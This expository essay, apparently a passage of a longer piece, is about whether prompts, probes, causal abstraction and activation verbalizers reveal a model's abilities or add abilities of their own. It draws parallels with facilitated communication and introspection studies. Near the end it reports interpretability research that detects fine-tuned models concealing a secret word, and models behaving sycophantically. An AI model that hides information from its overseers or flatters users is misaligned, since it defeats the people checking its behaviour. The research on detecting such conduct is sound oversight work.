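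A prompt can contribute more than a scratchpad because it can contain the procedure. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer, with fixed size and weights, can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each. The prompt acts as the program, and the transformer runs it, writing intermediate results as it goes. If success under *some* prompt were enough to count as having a capability, this transformer would have every capability that a computer can have.

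The transformer in the proof is a purpose-built interpreter, so the theorem doesn't show that any commercial model can run arbitrary programs. But commercial models follow instructions, and an evaluator who rewrites a prompt until the model passes is in effect searching through programs. The evaluator may find a prompt that contains the method, as the worksheet did, or one that happens to suit the test questions.

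The second danger is easy to calculate. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses on a test of 20 yes-or-no questions, with fresh guesses for every prompt. Its chance of getting at least 17 right with any one prompt is about 0.13%. If the evaluator tries 1,000 prompts and reports the best, the chance that at least one reaches 17 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00129)^{1000} \approx 0.72.$$

Testing the winning prompt on new questions would expose this kind of success, because the prompt's score would fall back to about 10 out of 20. A prompt that contains a correct method would still work on new questions, so someone has to read the prompt to find the method.

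However, no prompt removes the limit on a single pass. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if a model answers immediately, its accuracy cannot exceed the task's "ceiling", the best accuracy any circuit of similar fixed depth and size could reach. The proof covers restatements of the question and meaningless filler tokens, which let the model compute more in parallel but add no sequential steps.

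### Why a powerful probe can find anything

With a probe, the worry is that the evaluator's own instrument does the work. Let *S* be a sentence, *R* the activations it produces and *T* some property of the sentence, such as whether its verb is plural. The mutual information *I*(*T*; *R*) is the number of bits by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*. The model computes *R* from *S* alone, so the data-processing inequality applies:

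$$I(T; R) \leq I(T; S).$$

Processing can lose information about the property but cannot add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) applies this to probes. If different sentences always produce different activations, no information is lost, so an ideal probe can extract exactly as much information about the property from the activations as from the sentences. This holds for every network that keeps its inputs distinct, even an untrained one. The amount of information depends on how far sentences determine the property, not on anything the network has learned.

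In the book example, the list of moves *s r s r* determines the final order, so activations that only store the list determine it too. A powerful enough probe could learn to apply the moves itself, and would then read ADEBC from a model that had never worked out any order.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that researchers cannot calculate *I*(*T*; *R*) directly, and that a trained probe, unlike an ideal one, gives only a lower estimate because some of its mistakes may come from the probe rather than the representation. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, which gives the tightest estimate. That is right for estimating the information, but someone who wants to know what the network has computed needs to measure how *easily* a probe can read the property, and must limit the probe or compare its accuracy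 with that on a control task. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the idea of ease precise by modeling a probe with limited data, for which processing can make a property easier to read.

Causal abstraction analysis intervenes on a network's activations and is meant to test what the network uses, not just what its activations contain. Researchers propose an algorithm and a map that links the activations to the algorithm's variables. They change the activations mapped to one variable, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Such a map can identify the input from the activations and carry out the algorithm itself.

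Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with random weights on completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", where the answer is Anna. The untrained models could not do the task, yet with flexible maps the interventions matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time. Most researchers use linear maps, which are less able to perform the task themselves, but that choice assumes that the network stores information linearly. They see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be allowed to be.

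### From possible help to actual help

The theorems establish what a method could add, which may differ from what it added in a given test. The scratchpad results concern inputs that grow without limit, but every benchmark has a longest question. For any fixed length, a large enough circuit can store all the answers. A model may therefore write a page of working for a question it could have answered in one pass.

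A model can lose accuracy without its scratchpad even when the question is not too deep for one pass. He and colleagues gave a version of their puzzle in words to Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. With four moves, the largest model scored 62% with its scratchpad, but no model scored above 3% without one. Depth cannot explain this failure, because a two-layer network trained on the puzzle had tracked about eight moves. The Qwen3 models also failed without a scratchpad on versions that a shallow circuit can solve. They may never have learned to do such puzzles in one pass, or they may have needed the scratchpad to work through the long written instructions.

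Merrill and Sabharwal warn that proving some transformer can use a scratchpad to solve a problem doesn't show that training will produce such a transformer. The firmest conclusion about an actual test is that if a model beats the task's known ceiling, the content of its scratchpad must have contributed, however the model was trained. But nobody knows the ceiling for a set of competition mathematics problems, so evaluators have to measure the scratchpad's contribution there by removing or altering it and comparing the results.

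## Evidence from people whose performance was changed by the test

Psychologists have made such comparisons for over a century, because a testing method can also change or even produce a person's performance.

### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication is a technique for people who speak little or not at all, many of them autistic. A facilitator supports the person's hand or arm at a keyboard. The method seemed to reveal hidden abilities, because people who had never spoken appeared to type sentences and even long reports.

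Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested the 12 most competent users in an autism program, with 9 facilitators. They showed the users pictures of familiar objects and asked them to type the names. In one condition, only the user saw the picture; in another, the user typed without help; and in a third, the user and the facilitator each saw a picture, either the same or different. The users couldn't do the task unaided, and when the two pictures differed, the only correct names they typed were for the facilitator's picture. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website that campaigns against facilitated communication, reports that the facilitators firmly believed in the method and had expected the study to support it.

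The results from the condition with different pictures are the hardest to explain away. Defenders of the method have suggested nerves or trouble finding words, and either could explain wrong answers alone, but nerves would not lead a user who was shown a key to type "cup" when only the facilitator had seen a cup.

Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before facilitation, with it, and again after 20 hours of training. A screening procedure kept the facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions. Nobody showed unexpected literacy in the tests, even after the training, although some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training sessions. A later review, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), found unequivocal evidence that facilitators write the messages.

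The facilitators were not lying. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) showed how easily people can supply answers themselves without realizing it. Sixty-four students who were asked to answer yes-or-no questions at random still got 82% of the easy ones right. In a later experiment, 19 students each had a partner's fingers resting on their own and tried to sense from the movements which key the partner wanted to press. The partner worked for the experimenters and heard no questions, yet the students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly and credited the partner with an average of 36% of the influence on the answers. Students who believed more strongly in facilitated communication gave the partner more credit but were not noticeably more accurate. A facilitator's confidence that the answers come from someone else is therefore poor evidence that they do.

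The dispute continues over newer methods in which the helper holds a letter board instead of the person's hand. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, found no study that adequately tested who writes these messages. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that the psychologist Vikram Jaswal considers their criteria too narrow because they exclude evidence such as eye tracking. Other advocates say that hiding information from the helper makes users anxious. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, had tried to avoid that problem with the older method by testing 11 pairs in familiar surroundings with staff they knew. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds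 no new evidence*, count that study as evidence of facilitator influence. Without adequate tests, the newer methods have been neither proven nor disproven.

Some evidence also suggests that users of the older method contribute to the text. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* reports traces of both the user's and the facilitator's style. But the analysis cannot separate their contributions sentence by sentence, so it doesn't show who supplied the content.

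### Thinking aloud and explaining

Researchers who want to know how people solve problems often ask them to talk while they work. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that this doesn't change how people solve the problem if they only voice the thoughts they are already having. Someone multiplying 24 by 6 might say "six fours are 24, six twenties are 120, 144." If the researcher asks her to explain why she split up the 24, she has to come up with a reason she may not have needed to get the answer, and doing so could change how she solves the next problem.

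*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) tested this prediction by combining 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. The effect of simply thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero (*r* = −.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. An average near zero doesn't rule out effects on particular tasks, and other researchers have found that thinking aloud can interfere with recognizing faces or solving puzzles that depend on a sudden insight.

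Explaining can also help people learn. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked 14 eighth-graders to explain a science text to themselves as they read, without extensive training. The comparison group read the text twice, which kept study time the same, according to Matuschak's summary of the experiment. The pupils who explained were better at recalling the material and applying it to new questions.

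The request to explain contained no facts about the subject, but it led the pupils to connect the facts in the text. A teacher who used it to check what they already understood would also have added to their understanding. The pupils kept their gains when the prompting stopped, unlike a keyboard user who loses the facilitator. However, *Eliciting explanations* (2016) reviews a growing number of studies in which the same kind of prompting improved some aspects of learning and reduced others.

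### Coaching and tests that teach on purpose

Simply taking a test can raise a person's next score. *Retesting in Selection Settings* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests and found that scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation on a retest, or about four points on an IQ scale. The gain was larger when people also received coaching or saw the same questions again.

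Most of these people probably did not become more intelligent between the two tests. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) found in *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* that retest gains were smallest on the subtests that best measure general intelligence. But the first score can be the less accurate one. A candidate who leaves blanks because she mistakenly thinks wrong answers lose marks will score too low, and a coach who corrects her removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability. If the coach instead teaches her the pattern behind one type of question, her score may rise without her reasoning improving elsewhere. An examiner can check for this by giving her a different test of the same ability, with unfamiliar types of question.

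Dynamic assessment includes coaching in the test. The examiner tests a child without help, teaches the skill, and tests again without help on new problems. Some versions instead count how many hints a child needs. The idea draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who pointed out that two children with the same unaided score may differ in what they can do with guidance. Reuven Feuerstein developed such tests in Israel for immigrant children. He thought their low scores on ordinary tests understated how much they could learn.

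Suppose the teacher from the long division example had used this method. The boy gets no problems right without instructions. She teaches him the procedure for half an hour, takes the instructions away and gives him ten new problems, and he gets eight right. She can report that he learned long division quickly, which may be what she needs to know to decide whether to move him to a harder class. His score is not evidence that he could do long division all along, because her lesson gave him the ability.

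So a test that creates an ability can still be a valid measure of something else. The teacher needs evidence for this interpretation too, such as evidence that children with large gains go on to learn more at school. *The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* (Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs, 2008) reviewed 24 studies and found some evidence that dynamic assessment can improve on the predictions of ordinary tests. Gains are also easy to misread. The girl who had only forgotten where the remainder goes might improve as much as the boy by remembering rather than learning. A child who starts near full marks has little room to improve, and some of any gain comes from taking the test twice. To separate the effects of teaching and practice, the examiner needs a group that takes both tests without the lesson.

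### When outsiders explain a choice just as well

The tests described so far changed how well people performed a task. Asking people why they did something may instead lead them to make up an explanation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgments. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause, and their answer is right when that cause happens to be the real one.

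In one of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named things from various categories. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but when asked to explain their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

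In another study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

To find out where people's explanations of their own behavior come from, Nisbett and Wilson compared them with outsiders' guesses. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, so they could calculate how much each detail changed the judgments. The participants then said how much each detail had influenced them. A separate group who never saw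 the file guessed how such details would affect someone's opinion.

| Quality judged | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |

For the first three qualities, participants' reports had little to do with what had influenced their judgments but closely matched the guesses of observers who had not read the file. Participants' reports about intelligence were very accurate, but so were the observers' guesses, which correlated .98 with the real effects. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of introspection if an observer with a general description of the situation can do as well.

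Comparing participants with observers is more useful than counting correct reports, but a tie doesn't prove that people lack access to their own minds. When observers score .98, participants can hardly do better, so the test is most informative on questions that observers get wrong. These correlations also compare group averages across only five details, so they could miss an individual who knew that the coffee had put her off. Critics who reanalyzed the data found evidence that participants had some access. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other limits, including that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

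Ericsson and Simon were more optimistic about introspection than Nisbett and Wilson, and *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their disagreement as typical of a polarized debate. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ericsson and Simon mainly defended reports of thoughts as they occur. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a good deal about their current sensations and what they are paying attention to, but doubt that this knowledge shows them what caused a judgment.

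Further questioning may not settle the matter, because the questions can suggest the answer. In a series of learning experiments, a researcher said "uh-huh" whenever a participant used a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun, and participants began to use more of them. Early researchers reported that participants did not notice the connection between their words and the "uh-huh". Others questioned participants at greater length and found that everyone who had learned was aware of the connection. Many psychologists replied that the questions had suggested it to them.

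In Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord moving, and they soon thought of making a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned this hint. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirled on a cord. All of them said it had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

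### Training people to introspect

Nisbett and Wilson did not test whether coaching in introspection would improve people's performance. Edward Titchener, who ran the psychology laboratory at Cornell University from the 1890s, had made such coaching central to his work. He trained observers to report basic sensations instead of objects. An observer looking at a table was supposed to describe patches of color and brightness, and Titchener treated the answer "a table" as a mistake.

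Titchener's critics suspected that his training taught observers what to report. Psychologists at Würzburg in Germany said their observers sometimes had thoughts without any mental images. Titchener's observers reported images or bodily sensations in similar cases, and he argued that the Würzburg observers had missed them. Each laboratory could blame the other's methods, and neither had an independent record of what its observers had experienced. Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar difficulty with stockbrokers, who can say fairly accurately how they weigh the facts about a company, perhaps because they remember the rules from their training. They suggest asking brokers for these weights before showing them any companies. If those answers predict the brokers' decisions as well as the weights they report afterward, then introspection didn't make the later reports more accurate.

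Some of Titchener's exercises did allow an independent check. When two loud notes sound together, a listener may faintly hear a third, whose frequency is the difference between the other two. For example, notes of 700 and 1,000 hertz can produce one of 300 hertz. Eric Schwitzgebel (2004), in *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended*, points out that a trainer can calculate this pitch in advance and so tell whether a student has learned to hear it. If a student can identify the third note for new pairs without knowing the formula, the training has probably sharpened her hearing. No such calculation could check reports of imageless thought, so agreement among trained observers could have come from the training alone.

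### Running the same controls on a model

An evaluator can run some of these controls better on a model than on a person. Chi and colleagues needed two groups of pupils because the same pupil could not read the text for the first time both with and without being asked to explain it. With groups this small, some of the difference may come from which pupils were in each group. With a model, the evaluator can clear the text and any stored memory, then repeat a question thousands of times with and without the request to explain. An evaluator who fine-tunes a copy of the model can also still test the original, whereas the boy's teacher cannot test him as he was before her lesson.

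The different-picture test does not apply to every elicitation method. The facilitator's picture could reach the keyboard only through the facilitator, but a hint in a prompt reaches the model directly, and the model may follow a wrong hint as a pupil may follow a misprinted worksheet. The test suits a verbalizer better, because a verbalizer can have information that the model it describes never received. Observer controls also apply to models, although the right outside observer may be another model instead of a person.

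Resetting a model does not undo its pretraining. A person taking an ability test can usually say whether she has seen the questions before. A model's training text may include the questions, the answers and many explanations of how to reach them, and every copy has had the same practice. Comparing copies can show what a prompt adds, but not how the model would have done without that practice. Finding that out would require training another model on text that leaves the material out.

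## Experiments on probes and verbalizers

Researchers can run such comparisons on probes with little compute. A probe is small, so they can retrain it on a meaningless task or on an untrained network and see how much of its accuracy remains.

### How a probe learns

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. They take sentences in which linguists have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on, run the model on them, and record its activations for each word at one layer. Then they train a classifier to predict the tags from the activations, and test it on new sentences.

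The simplest classifier is a linear probe. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, it amounts to

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where *h* is the list of activations for one word, and *W* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns. Each tag gets a score that is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer probe has one or more extra layers in between, which let it combine activations in more complicated ways.

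If the probe gets 97% of the tags right, the activations must contain enough information to predict them. The data-processing argument already leads us to expect this of any network that keeps its inputs distinct. The probe could score this well because the model had sorted the words into nouns and verbs, or because the activations did little more than identify each word and the probe had learned from its own training examples that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that memorized each word's usual tag would score well.

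### Random tags as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a standard collection of newspaper sentences with 45 possible tags. Their control task goes as follows:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random.
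2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Test it on new sentences.

In the sentence "They record a record", the tags might look like this:

| Word | They | record | a | record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control tag | number | adjective | verb | adjective |

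ELMo cannot have learned that "record" is an adjective, since a random draw made it one. A probe can get the control tags right only by recognizing each word from its activations and remembering which tag goes with it. For words that never came up in training, it has to guess. Hewitt and Liang then define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

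Their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were as follows:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. The large multilayer probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task, so its extra capacity mostly went into memorizing. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular method at the time for constraining probes, didn't reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, a multilayer probe did slightly better on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

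Low selectivity shows that the probe could have reached its score even if ELMo didn't encode parts of speech, but it doesn't show that ELMo fails to encode them. High selectivity is not conclusive either, because the control task only detects whether a probe memorizes words. A probe can also construct a category itself by combining simpler signals. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag was singular. They suspect that the probe combined one signal for plural endings with another for proper nouns.

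### Comparing with an untrained network

The older safeguard is a random-weights control. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a version of ELMo whose upper layers, which take in the surrounding words, had never been trained. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on the second layer of the real ELMo, so accuracy alone gives little evidence that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained one, so the probe on the trained network had probably relied less on recognizing individual words.

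Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed in *Probing via Prompting* that the control score depends on the network as well as the probe, contrary to what this comparison assumes. They trained several probes on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset. They also tried their own method, which adds a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to the input and trains only the prefix, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

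| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy is much lower when the network's weights are random than when they are trained, so it doesn't measure only what the probe can learn by itself. A trained GPT-2 seems to make words easier to tell apart, which also helps a probe memorize arbitrary tags.

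The two safeguards also lead to different conclusions about which method is best. The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three (19.8, against 40.8 for the linear probe), which suggests that it learns the most of the task itself. But on the random network it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least, and Li, Cotterell and Sachan trust this second result.

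They take the prefix's failure on random weights as evidence that it learns little by itself. But the prefix works through the network's own layers, and they acknowledge that the noise in a random network may stop it from learning. If so, we can infer little from that failure about how much the prefix could learn in a trained network. The same caution applies to fine-tuning, which also needs a working network to build on. A random-weights control is most informative for a separate probe that reads the activations from outside.

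The random GPT-2 also did far worse than Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, on which a linear probe still reached 96.3%, probably because their network kept ELMo's trained representations of individual words and only the layers above them were untrained. Anyone who reports an untrained baseline should therefore say which parts were untrained.

Another safeguard counts the cost of the probe as well as its mistakes. Barez and colleagues credit this approach, description-length probing, to Elena Voita and Ivan Titov. Imagine sending all the correct tags to a colleague who already has the activations. You could send her a probe, followed by corrections for the words it gets wrong. The description length is the total number of bits:

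$$L = L(\text{probe}) + L(\text{tags} \mid \text{activations, probe}).$$

Sending a random dictionary that gives each of 10,000 words one of 45 equally likely tags takes 10,000 × log₂ 45, or about 55,000 bits, and no rule can shorten it. If the activations already separate nouns from verbs, a short rule conveys most of the tag information. Hewitt and Liang saw a related effect when they gave their probes fewer training sentences. Selectivity rose, because the real task takes fewer examples to learn than an arbitrary list does.

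### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

All these safeguards concern how easily a probe can read a property, but the model may never use that property. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

To test for use, researchers intervene. A common method takes the direction *ŵ* along which a linear probe separates its classes and deletes that component from the activations while the model runs:

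$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

After deleting a property, researchers conclude that the model needed it if the model does worse at its task, and that it didn't if performance stays the same. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the property in place.

Suppose a model has only two activations and stores a property *y* in both, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second copy. If the model's later layers also use the first copy, its performance collapses even though *y* is still stored in the second. If they use the second copy, its performance doesn't change, even though the model depends on *y*.

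Jiang checked for this by training a new probe after each deletion. The experiments used small networks of several designs that tracked the parity of a string of bits, the order of three items, or the depth of nested brackets. In every case, the new probe was as accurate as the original. Deleting one direction from the bracket-tracking transformer reduced its task accuracy by almost a third, yet a new probe still read the depth perfectly.

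A better test is to find a direction, delete it, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. On parity and the three-item task, deleting a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Deleting the whole set showed that the networks did depend on the information. It eliminated between 78% and 98% of that accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

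The bracket task was harder to interpret because the procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 directions, and at that scale even random deletions did serious damage. In larger, pretrained models, some information usually remained after the maximum number of deletions. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, so information encoded nonlinearly may survive. In one training run on parity, Jiang erased all linearly readable information from a layer and the model still solved the task, so the probe had found real information that the model didn't need in linearly readable form.

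### Verbalizers bring knowledge of their own

A linear probe for 45 tags can only output one of those tags. A verbalizer could add much more information of its own, because it generates sentences and can draw on general knowledge.

Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. Researchers take an activation from the model under study, the target, and run a language model on a separate prompt, replacing one token's activation with the one they took. Barez and colleagues give the example of a word-repetition prompt ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?"), with the activation inserted at the question mark. The model's continuation should then name whatever the activation represents. Because the model was never trained to interpret activations inserted this way, its answers can be poor even when the activation contains the information.

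Trained verbalizers avoid this problem. For a method called LatentQA, Alexander Pan and colleagues paired activations with questions and correct answers, then fine-tuned a language model to produce the answers. One of their prompts tells the target model to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris. The verbalizer receives only the activations from that prompt and has to explain how the assistant will write its reply.

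Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether these methods reveal anything about a target model beyond the text it was given. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier research. For example, the target processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, served as both target and verbalizer. As a control, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations.

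They also tested whether the verbalizer could be succeeding by working out from the activations what the text said, then answering from its own knowledge. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the questions.

| Question | Original text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Reconstructed text |
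|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes came last even though it had more chances. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer in turn and counted a success if any output contained the answer.

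The trained verbalizer must have used the activations, since it never saw the text. But the text-only model, like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, did as well without inside access, so the verbalizer's score is no evidence that it learned anything from the target except what the text was about. The reconstruction result shows that the activations carry enough of the text for the verbalizer to work out the topic and answer from its own knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the verbalizer does this. The target might have retrieved "dollar" itself, and the verbalizer might have read that answer from the activations. These questions can't separate the two possibilities when both models know the same facts.

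### Giving the two models different facts

Li and colleagues therefore gave the target model information that the verbalizer lacked, much as Wheeler and colleagues had shown the facilitator and the user different pictures. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, with details such as home country, favorite food and favorite sport. The verbalizer, which had no access to the biographies, received the target's activations on questions about these people and had to state the facts.

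When the facts in the data fitted what one might guess from people's names, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. The verbalizer's answers then matched the original, stereotypical facts more often than the ones the target had learned, because it was answering from its own associations with the names. In a third version of the data, where both the people and their attributes were pure fantasy, accuracy was zero on all six kinds of question.

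In the reverse test, the researchers trained the verbalizer on the fantasy facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never seen them. A faithful verbalizer should score zero, but this one averaged 0.27 across the six questions, slightly more than the 0.24 it had averaged in an experiment where both models had learned such facts. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the training data had at most ten possible answers to each question. But the comparison gives no sign that the target model's knowledge helped.

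But a verbalizer can also fail because the information is hard to find in the target's activations. In the experiment where both models had learned the facts, a linear probe on those activations averaged only about 0.25. The target could answer questions about the people, but the answers may not have been easy to read from its activations before anyone asked. The zeros therefore don't show that verbalizers can never report facts they don't already know.

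### Secrets that are not in the text

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they can. Its verbalizers, called activation oracles, were trained on about a million examples of several kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the target's instructions. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words before or after the ones whose activations it received. The target's activations are rescaled to match the size of the oracle's own and inserted into the oracle at placeholder tokens.

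The oracle's training activations all came from the original target model. The researchers applied the oracle to fine-tuned copies of that model. One set of copies plays a version of the game Taboo, in which each copy gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and the prompts don't contain the word either. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

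In this kind of test, a success rate of 21% can be meaningful because we can calculate the best rate to expect without the activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran the game with 20 secret words, one for each copy of the model, and gave every copy the same 100 prompts. Someone who saw only a prompt such as "Hint me" could not tell the copies apart. Any answer would be right for at most one copy in 20, so the expected success rate could not exceed 5%. Their four oracles reached between 17% and 65%, so they must have drawn on information in the activations that the visible text doesn't contain.

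Torrielli and colleagues also gave the oracles a list of the 20 words and had them score each one. This raised accuracy in every case, and more than doubled it in one. The list is a substantial hint, but it was the same for all 20 copies, so it can't explain how an oracle picks the right word for each copy. The list helped partly because oracles answering freely tend to guess generic words such as "secret".

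Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own version of the invented-biography data. The prompt contained only the person's name. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracles on open-weight models, and to 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These results are better than those of Li and colleagues, but still well short of reliable.

Relying on an oracle's answers can also under-elicit it, making it look less able than it is. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle whether a model was being sycophantic. The oracle answered "No" almost regardless of the activations and was right only half the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead looked at how much probability it gave to "Yes", it ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

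Bauer and colleagues also tried to write questions that an oracle could not answer just by reconstructing the text. In one, the target is about to abandon a line of reasoning and the oracle has to explain why. Given the activations from the last 50 tokens, an oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5, better than the same underlying model scored when given the full text. With only the last activation, it averaged 1.26. This test is more demanding than the fact questions because it compares the oracle with a model that has read the full text, but another language model had to grade the answers.

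Oracles often invent details, and Torrielli and colleagues found no useful signal in the confidence their oracles stated. It does help to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item in the Taboo game and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. This raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of the items.

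### Taking the verbalizer apart

Removing parts of the verbalizer is another way to find out where an answer comes from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a design that makes this easy. An adapter translates the target's activations into artificial tokens, and a separate language model, the decoder, reads those tokens and answers questions. The researchers first train the adapter to help the decoder reconstruct the source text, then train both parts on questions about that text.

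The ordinary decoder did poorly without activations, especially on questions of fact, so the questions alone didn't reveal the answers. Attaching a random, untrained adapter didn't help. A fine-tuned decoder with no adapter did much better on classification, where it could learn what a typical answer looks like, but it remained weak at retrieving facts and summarizing, which only the complete system did well. So the decoder got much of its skill at answering from training, but it needed the activations for the details.

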